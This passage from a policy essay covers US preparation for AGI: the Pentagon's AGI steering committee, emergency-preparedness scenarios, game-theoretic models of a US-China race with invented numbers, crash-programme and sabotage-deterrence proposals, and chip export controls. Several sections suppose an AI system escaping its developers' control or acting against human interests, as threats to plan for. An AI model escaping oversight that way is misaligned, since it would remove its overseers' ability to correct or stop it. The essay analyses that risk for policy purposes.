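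Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes the department's AI strategy at length, including faster targeting, drones and data centres, but mentions neither the committee nor AGI. This suggests that the committee was not prominent in the department's plans at that point.

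Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, has shown the clearest interest of anyone in Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for both. His suggested questions all concern competition with China, including how well the United States can predict, before their release, what Chinese systems will do, whether automated AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and how to find secret data centres.

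Banks also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May. Basumallik and colleagues describe the request as an encouraging sign but do not mention a reply. Banks addressed his next letter about advanced AI, in May, to other departments and the White House. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing the risks of AI but had so far avoided that responsibility, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian news report.

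The committee now has a more prominent rival, the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate AI policy across the government. President Trump announced its leaders on 4 October. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, as one of them. His office also gives him a seat on the steering committee. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as another member and reports that the force has 120 days to send the president its findings. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the committee's report is due.

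The two groups could share their analysis, but officials who sit on both have an obvious reason to put the president's report first. The force is also considering whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, which is outside the committee's remit. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Congress has authorised the committee, which must publish at least part of its findings.

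### Earlier findings on readiness

Researchers had been pointing to gaps in American preparations well before Congress acted. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, tested the federal government against three invented emergencies:

- A company automates its own AI research, progress accelerates, and the company loses control of the resulting system.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, the learned numbers that allow someone to run it.
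- A company publishes a model's weights, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards that stop it from helping people to make biological weapons.

Wasil and colleagues chose these cases because they were plausible, without estimating how likely they were. They then asked whether officials would learn of the danger, whether the warning would reach someone with authority, and whether that person could act in time.

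They found weaknesses at each stage. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, companies had to report the results of safety tests but not dangerous abilities that their staff noticed in other ways. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a superior might not understand why an AI that is good at AI research threatens national security. The government also had few plans for what to do next, and it cannot get a model's weights back once someone has stolen or published them.

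Section 1535 helps most with passing on warnings, because it requires some of the Pentagon's most senior people to think about AGI before there is a crisis. It helps them much less to detect a crisis. In two of the three scenarios, company employees are among the first to see the danger, so Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview them regularly and to place auditors inside the companies. The committee has no power to do either.

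Recent events make this gap more serious. In the loss-of-control scenario, AI first speeds up a company's research two to three times and then tenfold. Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for Anthropic in November 2026, using evidence that METR could gather only because the company gave it access. The scenario is fiction, and a speed-up of 1.7 times does not mean that the rest of it will happen. But a Pentagon committee that relied on public information would have learned about the acceleration no earlier than anyone else.

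The committee would also be too slow to manage an emergency. Wasil and colleagues think the government should halt development of a dangerous system and secure its weights within 48 hours. A committee that meets quarterly could write and rehearse the plan, but somebody else would have to carry it out. Wasil and colleagues recommend a permanent preparedness office to forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans and alert the president, modelled on the pandemic office created after COVID-19.

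About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed the same problem at the US Capitol in September 2025. The organisers summarised the meeting in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Some participants expected AGI within the decade, others expected it in ten to twenty years, and others thought it was too far off to deserve attention now. They broadly agreed that this uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early. Several speakers described federal efforts as fragmented and aimed mostly at current AI systems, and the organisers concluded that the government had no robust plans for the dangers of future systems.

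This is a record of opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the meeting and helped to organise it, so the agreement may partly reflect who attended. The meeting took place three months before section 1535 became law, but the Federation of American Scientists suggests measures that go well beyond the committee, including a hub modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center that would combine intelligence and planning from across the government. The law gives the Pentagon a planning group but does not connect its work to that of civilian agencies.

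### A January report and a 2027 forecast

If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the committee's first report will come out less than a year beforehand. Any recommendation that needs a new law would probably have to wait for the next annual defence act. If Congress follows its 2025 timetable, that act will pass in December 2027, the month the committee expires. On the shortest forecasts, therefore, the report will be useful mainly for guiding what the Pentagon does under its existing powers.

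The evidence may also be out of date by January. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. METR's findings at Anthropic came out only in November, so members who decided in the summer how they expect AI to develop will need to revise their view before they publish.

Section 1533 of the same act requires a separate Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028, after the steering committee has ended. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research. The most powerful models may at first have far fewer users than that, which would leave them out of the assessment.

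The committee is no better suited to longer timelines. If AGI arrives when Hassabis expects, or transformative AI around Ord's median date, the committee will have closed before the event it was meant to plan for. Congress set an end date for the planning without choosing a date for AGI. An end date can be useful if it makes legislators review what they have created, and they could still extend this one. An extension would take little more than senior officials' time, so it would be worthwhile on almost any forecast if the committee were doing serious work.

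### Planning without a budget

The law gives the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements. Another Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Officials told the auditors that this was because of other priorities. The division that organises the council had filled three of its ten posts, and the council still had no charter setting how often it should meet.

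Section 1535 avoids one of these failings by requiring quarterly meetings, but it cannot supply the missing staff. However, the steering committee's members have far more power than the committee itself. They include the under secretary who manages the department's budget; the deputy secretary, who already decides on requests to waive the normal reviews of autonomous weapons; and the vice chairman, who is one of the officials who must approve such weapons. If they agreed on a policy, they could put much of it into effect without any action by Congress. The Pentagon has used similar committees to push through changes in software and autonomous systems, so this one could still be effective without formal powers.

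It may be harder to persuade these officials to slow down when caution requires it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI not doing what its operators intend. This is also an argument from asymmetry, but the mistake to avoid is falling behind a rival. Kraus thinks the department may apply section 1533 with less concern for safety than the text suggests, and the same could happen to the "risk-informed" strategy that the steering committee must write. In September Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

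Even so, the committee could do a lot by January with few resources. It could adopt a working definition of AGI based on what a system can do, such as automating a large part of AI research, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends. It could then choose triggers, name the official who must respond to each, and ask the intelligence agencies to watch for the triggers abroad. The law requires measurable goals, which gives the committee a reason to do this, and the assignments could remain in force after the committee closes. A report that only described the technology would probably become outdated as quickly as Britain's first set of scenarios did.

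## Preparing against a rival: a crash programme or a strategy of stability

The asymmetry argument changes when a country has a rival, as in the Pentagon's AI strategy, because the harm from being unprepared then depends partly on what the rival has done. If neither the United States nor China can stop AI-run cyberattacks when transformative AI arrives, both are vulnerable and each has a reason to hold back. The United States is much worse off if only China can stop them.

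Preparing can also change what the rival does. If Washington hardens its data centres and buys far more computing power, officials in Beijing can't easily tell whether it wants to protect itself or to win. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. What one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe, so the other arms too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps points out that AI makes the dilemma worse, because nobody can count a rival's datasets and code as they could count its missiles.

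The break-even rule therefore needs another term. Start a measure now if

p × H > c + r × K

where r is how much the measure raises the probability that the rival starts racing, and K is what that race would cost. Take the earlier measure that averts 10 units of harm, has a 35 percent chance of making the difference and costs 1 extra unit. It passes easily. But if it makes the rival 15 percentage points more likely to race, and the race would cost 20 units, the total cost rises to 4 and the measure fails. (These last two numbers are invented.) A team that evaluates AI systems hardly alarms anyone, so its r is close to zero. Supporters of a crash programme can say that its r is zero too, because China is racing already. If they are right, the extra term disappears.

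### A game with two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice as a game. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of war, misuse or an AI that escapes control.

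RAND's model leaves A, B and x as symbols, so this example uses invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 20 percent for x. A country that races alone can then expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus the shared cost. The table shows what one country can expect when that cost is low and when it is high.

| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 |
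| It races and the other does not | 74 | 44 |
| The other races and it does not | 26 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, racing is the best reply to anything the other country does, since 74 is more than 60 and 50 is more than 26. Both countries therefore race and end up with 50 each, although they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the shared cost is 40, a country that expects restraint does better to restrain itself as well, because racing would bring it only 44. In general, racing is the best reply to restraint if

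(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 24. If each country would lose 100 units in a disaster, restraint is the better reply only when racing raises the probability of disaster by more than 24 percentage points. If each would lose 1,000 units, the threshold is 2.4 points.

Restraint can also become stable if the winner's advantage is smaller, even when the shared risk is no larger. If coming second were worth 70 units instead of 20, racing alone would gain only 9 units before the shared cost, so even a cost of 10 would make restraint stable. Analysts disagree about how much the winner would gain. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves and become lasting dominance, and suggests that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in allowing the second kind. James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry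 World House volume, doubts that even a huge lead would be decisive in war. He expects decoys, randomised deployments and other delivery systems to preserve a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. In his view, a country that came second would be poorer and weaker, but its rival still could not safely invade it.

A large shared risk makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, with a payoff of 20 rather than −4. This follows from the assumption that one careless programme is as dangerous as two. If adding a second programme reduced the country's payoff by more than 24, restraint would be the better response even to a racing rival.

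### How a short timeline changes the game

In a second version of the model, the countries play every year until AGI arrives, and they collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each country gets 10 units a year if both restrain themselves, while one that races alone gets 8, because haste takes money away from useful products. If both commit to one course from the start and the shared cost is 10, restraint is stable only if

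(annual chance of AGI) × 14 < (annual chance of no AGI) × 2

Here a country that races alone gains 14 if AGI arrives and loses 2 in each year that it does not. The expected gain and loss are equal when the annual chance of AGI is 12.5 percent. Ord's forecast works out at roughly 4 percent a year, so two governments that shared his view could both hold back. If both believed the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, both would race, even though the prize and the danger would be the same.

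Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to the other's racing by racing too. Suppose both start with restraint but race permanently once either has raced, and a year in which both race brings each only 5 units. Restraint then holds for annual chances up to about 54 percent. The threat works only if each side would notice within the year that the other had started racing, and if AGI does not arrive first. Spending on detection may therefore support restraint as much as reducing the size of the prize would.

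In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing changes who wins but not when AGI arrives. A real race would presumably bring the date forward and leave unfinished some preparations that would otherwise have been ready. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the option of sabotage and finds that the countries would sabotage each other even though both would grow faster by cooperating. Repeating the game makes competition worse in Root's model but can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues', so repetition alone is not a reliable way to calm a rivalry. Both models allow cooperation when the shared risks are large enough.

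### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for a crash programme is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to fund a programme like the one that built the first atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the government to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others at its suppliers.

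The commission's definition of AGI sets two standards. According to MeriTalk, it covers AI that at least equals people in every kind of mental work and that would also outdo the most brilliant of them at every task. The programme could reach the first standard years before the second, because matching people in general is much easier than beating the best of them at everything. The recommendation also gives no date by which China might succeed, although the case for a crash programme depends heavily on one.

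The proposal makes sense if the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, the shared risk is modest and China is already racing. Critics said there was little evidence that China was racing. The risk may also be more than modest. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that both parties were keen to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much, so a programme begun then would have had few safety rules to follow.

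The original Manhattan Project gives some reasons for caution about a new one. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The project took about three years from 1942, and Soviet spies inside it helped Moscow test its own bomb four years after the first American test. A programme of the same length started today would finish around the end of 2029, later than the earliest forecast dates for transformative AI. The commission's version might go faster because it would pay companies that already build advanced AI, but those companies are already racing to improve it.

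RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd think a strategy has to deal with five problems at once. AGI might give a state a sudden "wonder weapon", shift economic and military power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human interests, or make the competition itself unstable. A crash programme addresses the first two. Mitre told RAND that it "makes perfect sense" for someone whose priority is keeping the American lead, but that it might spur China to race and so worsen the instability. A moratorium keeps a rogue AI from escaping but may let China pull ahead. Mitre therefore warns against optimising for any one of the five problems.

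How people weigh these problems seems to depend on how much time they think they have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises show how people with this belief argue, but do not test whether the belief is true.

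### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, reject an AI Manhattan Project for a different reason. They think any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cyberattacks on data centres might be enough, but a state could also bomb the centres or, as Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, their power supply.

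Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If every government knows that a bid for dominance will fail, none has much reason to try. They would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, so the United States would still compete under their plan.

In the game with a shared cost of 10, a country that races alone expects 74 instead of 60. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave it with 40. The threat of sabotage then removes the incentive to race if the country's leaders believe that the chance of successful sabotage is above 41 percent, because racing alone gains 14 units and successful sabotage would take away 34. This is the chance that the rival would notice in time, dare to attack and succeed.

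*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes all of these. It argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

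The objection about intelligence is probably the most damaging. Even METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR. It might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake ordinary progress for one and attack.

These objections show that the threat of sabotage is a poor basis for policy, but they are weaker evidence that states would not try sabotage. The follow-up essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) argues that the tension comes from superintelligence itself and would exist whether or not anyone adopted the doctrine. That is plausible, because frightened leaders might attack even with poor odds. If so, governments need ways to make an attack less tempting, and threatening to attack is only one of several. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, lists the others: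 hardening and concealing AI facilities so that an attack would fail, and offering transparency or shared technology so that the rival prefers peace. He adds that threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

### AGI Rideout

Mueller has since developed the defensive side of this into a strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help American leaders avoid disaster and keep as many options as possible, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

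The name "strategy of stability" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons before they could respond, so leaders in a crisis might have had to fire at once. By the late 1960s each side had forces that could survive a first strike. Leaders could then wait before responding, which made misunderstandings less dangerous. On a RAND (2026) podcast, David Frelinger called time "an asset" for the same reason. He and Mueller compare the arrival of AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew can steer a little but mainly has to keep the boat upright.

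In the game, resilience raises a country's payoff if it comes second. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to race and less reason to attack. Each side can also build most of this resilience without the other's consent, a considerable advantage over a treaty. Since damage-resistant networks and spare capacity are also useful against ordinary attacks, much of the strategy would be low-regret.

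The strategy has limits. Some of it takes years, and Frelinger and Mueller expect a much longer transition than some people imagine. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the United States will have to get through the transition with roughly the defences it has now. Frelinger and Mueller also concentrate on conflict between states, so a government would need other measures against an AI system that escaped its own operators. Resilience can also look threatening, because a country that no longer fears retaliation might be more willing to attack. Its rival may worry about this even if the country has no such plan. Backups and spare parts are unlikely to cause that worry, but a system that is supposed to stop every incoming missile could well do so.

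### Is the danger in the waiting or in the race?

In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when states do not know their rivals' capabilities or red lines. She blames similar uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She argues that a fast and visible advance would shorten the period before AGI, and that AGI itself might then help by letting leaders simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side.

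Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies once held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He admits that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

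Some of this disagreement comes from their timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which leaves little ambiguity to remove and very little time for safety work. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, at least for mathematics, since AI did not master the hardest tier of FrontierMath until September 2026. His forecast for the end of 2027 is still close to the AI Futures Project's latest one.

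The rest of the disagreement is about transparency. Kreps assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test scores, computing power and energy use. But a country that expects to win a decisive lead has a strong reason to hide these, and she concedes that a state may lose out if it opens up and its rival does not. Faster development without openness would create both the danger that worries Kreps and the one that worries Brundage. It therefore seems better to pursue openness first, and to treat faster development as useful for stability only where rivals can see it.

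Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a narrower kind of openness. Inspecting AI the way governments inspect missiles would expose too many commercial and military secrets, so they propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree to make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. The agreement could stop a civilian project from looking like a weapon, but it would not reveal how close a laboratory was to AGI.

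### Different ways of being behind

A country can fall behind in several ways, and racing is warranted in only some of them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) lists five contests: technology, military power, adoption, the global market for AI, and the management of risk. A country could lead in the first and still do badly in the others. The table groups the main gaps by what would close them.

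| Behind in | What would help | Can a country fix it without racing? |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | Computing power, researchers, money | Mostly not |
| Military capability | Testing and using existing models, defences against the rival's | Partly |
| Adoption | Training, better purchasing rules, reliable products | Yes |
| Security of models | Vetting staff, hardening data centres, stricter access | Yes |
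| Ability to respond | Evaluators, emergency plans, backups, contacts abroad | Yes |

Military capability is the hardest case, because some of it depends on having the best model. But armed forces often fail to use what is already available. Mitre recommends giving the most advanced models to the people who run cyber operations, so that they learn what the models can and cannot do. A country can do this without training a larger model, though offensive exercises may worry a rival.

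Security deserves a higher spending priority than it usually gets. Brundage argues that leading companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing their models. If he is right, an American crash programme would partly benefit China too, and computing power would be the main limit on China's use of a stolen model. Export controls on chips target this limit. Suppose a race would put the United States two years ahead, but there is a 50 percent chance that a rival steals the result at once. The expected lead is then one year, and halving the risk of theft adds six months without speeding up development. Good security may increase the rival's fears by making a lead last longer, but it also reduces the chance that a reckless third party gets the model.

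Being unable to respond does the most harm when a country has other weaknesses too. A country whose models are a year behind, but which has working emergency plans and secure networks, might suffer less from an AI-run attack than a leader with neither. Jackson makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive strategy, which suggests that officials should not treat them as safety measures to be cut whenever competition intensifies.

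### Judging what the other side is doing

Both the game and the break-even rule depend on estimates of the rival, and officials often base these on the worst case. The "missile gap" shows how this can go wrong. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election. By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from spy satellites and cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The earlier figure had been roughly 6 to 20 times too high, and the United States was ahead.

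The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles over the following years anyway. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built a far larger force of its own. The bad estimate did not cause all of this, since both countries had other reasons to arm. Some of the American response was also sensible on any estimate. For instance, submarines that could survive a first strike contributed to the stability that Frelinger and Mueller want to reproduce.

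Officials can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The missile gap is therefore a reason to spend money on finding out what China is doing before spending much more on a response, not a reason to assume the best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crash programme would gain a government 12 units if its rival is racing but lose it 10 if the rival is not, because the programme would start the race the government feared. An official who assumed the worst would launch the programme and expect to gain 12, but if the chance that the rival is racing is 40 percent, the programme loses 1.2 units on average. A government that could find out first would launch it only when needed and gain 4.8 on average, so it should be willing to give up almost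 that much for the information.

Satellites are less useful for AI. They can show a new data centre, but not what a company is training in it or how much the model speeds up research. Public documents give outsiders some idea of what China's government is planning for. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to be in use across 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, with an "intelligent society" by 2035. Neither policy sets a date for AGI, though in 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

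This evidence fits a government that cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching AGI first. But a government with a secret crash programme would publish much the same documents, and Chinese companies may be racing whatever the official plans are. Estimates of 20 percent and 60 percent for the chance of a state-led Chinese race are therefore both defensible. In the crash programme example, someone who holds the lower estimate should wait, while someone who holds the higher one should start the programme.

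The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could narrow that disagreement even without a treaty. Abraham and colleagues expect both countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks. That requires each side to believe that the danger is large and that the other side believes it too. Officials could start by comparing their assessments of how an AI system might escape control, which would reveal less about their best models than an inspection would. They could then agree on a few observable signs of acceleration, such as very large new training centres, and on whom to call when one appears. In the repeated game, restraint lasts only if each side quickly notices when the other is racing, so a warning that arrived a year late would be of little use on the shortest timelines.

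## Chip export controls, a policy whose value depends on the date

American controls on selling AI chips to China could help the United States if transformative AI arrives soon, but could waste money and harm the country if it arrives late. The controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power now. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which takes years but could eventually supply more computing power than China would otherwise have had.

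The Biden administration announced export controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), they stop designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China. The United States had already tried similar controls against Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It could make foreign firms comply because almost every part of the chip supply chain has significant American inputs. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that such rules matter only while China cannot make cutting-edge chips itself, so the United States also had to slow China's progress in manufacturing, which it did by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

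### A model with a crossover

Suppose that the American lead is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power for AI. With chip controls, the lead is 10 in January 2027 and shrinks by 20 percent a year as China builds factories. Without them, Chinese companies buy American chips, so the lead is only 4, but it shrinks by 7 percent a year because they have less need of domestic ones. (All of these numbers are invented.) After t years the two leads are equal if

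10 × 0.8^t = 4 × 0.93^t

which gives a t of about 6.1. The crossover comes early in 2033.

| January of | Lead with controls | Lead without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2029 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 2031 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2033 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2035 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2037 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The controls more than double the US lead over China if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but they put China ahead if it arrives in 2038, Ord's median. Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, the chance of arrival before the crossover was 63 percent, while under Ord's it is between 20 and 50 percent.

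The decision also depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which may differ. Suppose that AI can arrive only in January 2029 or January 2037. The controls add 2.9 to the lead at the first date and subtract 0.9 at the second. A planner who values every point of lead equally should keep them if the earlier date has a chance above 23 percent. But the controls multiply the lead by 1.85 in 2029 and divide it by 1.80 in 2037, so a planner who cares about proportional changes should keep them only if that chance is above roughly 50 percent. Two officials with the same forecast could therefore disagree about the policy because they value the lead differently.

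The crossover date also depends heavily on how fast the lead shrinks. If the lead under controls shrank by 10 percent a year instead of 20, the crossover would move to late 2054. If smuggling cut the starting lead under controls from 10 to 6, and China built its factories just as quickly, the crossover would come in the second half of 2029. Leaky controls can provoke the same Chinese effort while denying China fewer chips.

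Some participants in the real debate make their advice conditional in a similar way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that the right controls depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls on every part of the supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) agrees that the right policy depends on the pace of progress, but concludes that progress has flattened, so the United States should sell more chips. It appeared in February, and METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic, which undercuts that premise. The conditional argument still holds, and would again favour selling more chips if progress did slow.

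### What the White House expected

In his Forethought essay, Ord uses the controls as an example of how different the world could be in 2035. He writes that they may have backfired by then, by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to become good at it. He also says, without citing a source, that the White House considered this while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

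Tarun Chhabra, who helped to design the policy while coordinating technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, partly supports Ord's account. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, published in September 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he sees almost no chance of stopping China from developing its own chips. He thinks the controls matter for a "window" in the meantime, because he expects transformative capabilities within about three years. This is close to the reasoning that Ord attributes to the White House. But Chhabra was describing his view in 2025, when he worked for Anthropic, a company that favours export controls and competes with Chinese developers. He does not say that officials weighed the risk of a backfire in 2022 and accepted it because they expected transformative AI soon.

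Ben Buchanan, another of the designers, gives a different account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, calling the controls a good policy "independent of AGI considerations" because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He also says that the best argument for a lead in computing power is that it buys time, and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". The Japan Times (2023) reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council similarly hoped that slowing China's military AI would leave time to agree on rules for AI weapons. A policy meant to buy time can be useful for only a limited period even if nobody has forecast AGI.

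The possibility of a backfire was publicly known before the October rule, when Rhodium Group, a research firm, warned that hastily designed policies could affect China's push for self-sufficiency. Ord's claim is therefore plausible, but the designers' accounts do not confirm it.

CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether Washington gave up leverage it could have used later by imposing controls when it did. In the paper's model, controls give their largest advantage at the start, so the ideal time to impose them would be shortly before transformative AI arrives. But a government would have to know that date in advance. China would also keep the chips it bought in the meantime, so late controls would increase the US lead by less than early ones.

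### Could controls work on long timelines too?

Supporters reply that controls on equipment prevent the backfire. In a CFR interview, Chris McGuire, who also worked on the policy at the White House, calls advanced chips the hardest thing in the world to make, because they need such complicated machines and supply chains. If China cannot buy the machines, it may make little progress on its own chips, however much it wants them. In the model, equipment controls that made the lead shrink half as fast would delay the crossover by more than two decades.

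This is a good argument for equipment controls, but the United States applied them less strictly than it could have. Buchanan says a more aggressive policy would have banned equipment sales to China outright, using America's legal reach over foreign products, instead of negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, describes a chart on which equipment exports doubled after the controls began. If that is right, China had a new reason to build factories and more machines to put in them. Buchanan would also have acted earlier to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Chhabra recommends controls on components and servicing, which could affect machines China has already installed. China might respond by making its own machines and parts, but that would probably take longer than making chips with foreign ones.

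The second reply is that a country needs computing power to run AI as well as to train it. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, describes how the case for controls has changed. Supporters first hoped to deny China certain military applications, and later the ability to build leading models. Now some hope only that the United States can run ten times more AI workers than China. On this view, chips still matter after China matches the best American model.

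That makes computing power more important at every date, but it doesn't show which country will have more of it. If the controls have backfired by 2035, China will have the extra AI workers. The argument can even count against controls. Suppose AI arrives in January 2031, when the lead in the model is 4.1 with controls and 3.0 without. Four years later, with both countries relying on AI workers, the lead is 1.7 with controls and 2.2 without. The controls would still have been worthwhile if the early advantage compounded, for example because the AI workers designed better chips. Otherwise, a planner has to consider the years after AI arrives as well as the arrival date.

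Labenz put the timeline objection to Sullivan. He thinks the controls will limit China if AGI comes within a few years, but he is unsure about a longer wait, since China might be able to build a chip industry in five years. Sullivan answered that a government should not hand a competitor something that could give it a military advantage, whatever the date. This is a strong reason not to sell a weapon, but a weaker reason not to sell a component that the competitor may learn to make sooner if it cannot buy it.

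Sullivan also finds it odd that people who compare the controls to the oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor tend to say that the controls don't work. The two claims conflict only if they are about the same period. A policy can hurt China badly in 2027 and have little effect, or backfire, in 2035.

### From a ban to sales, and back again

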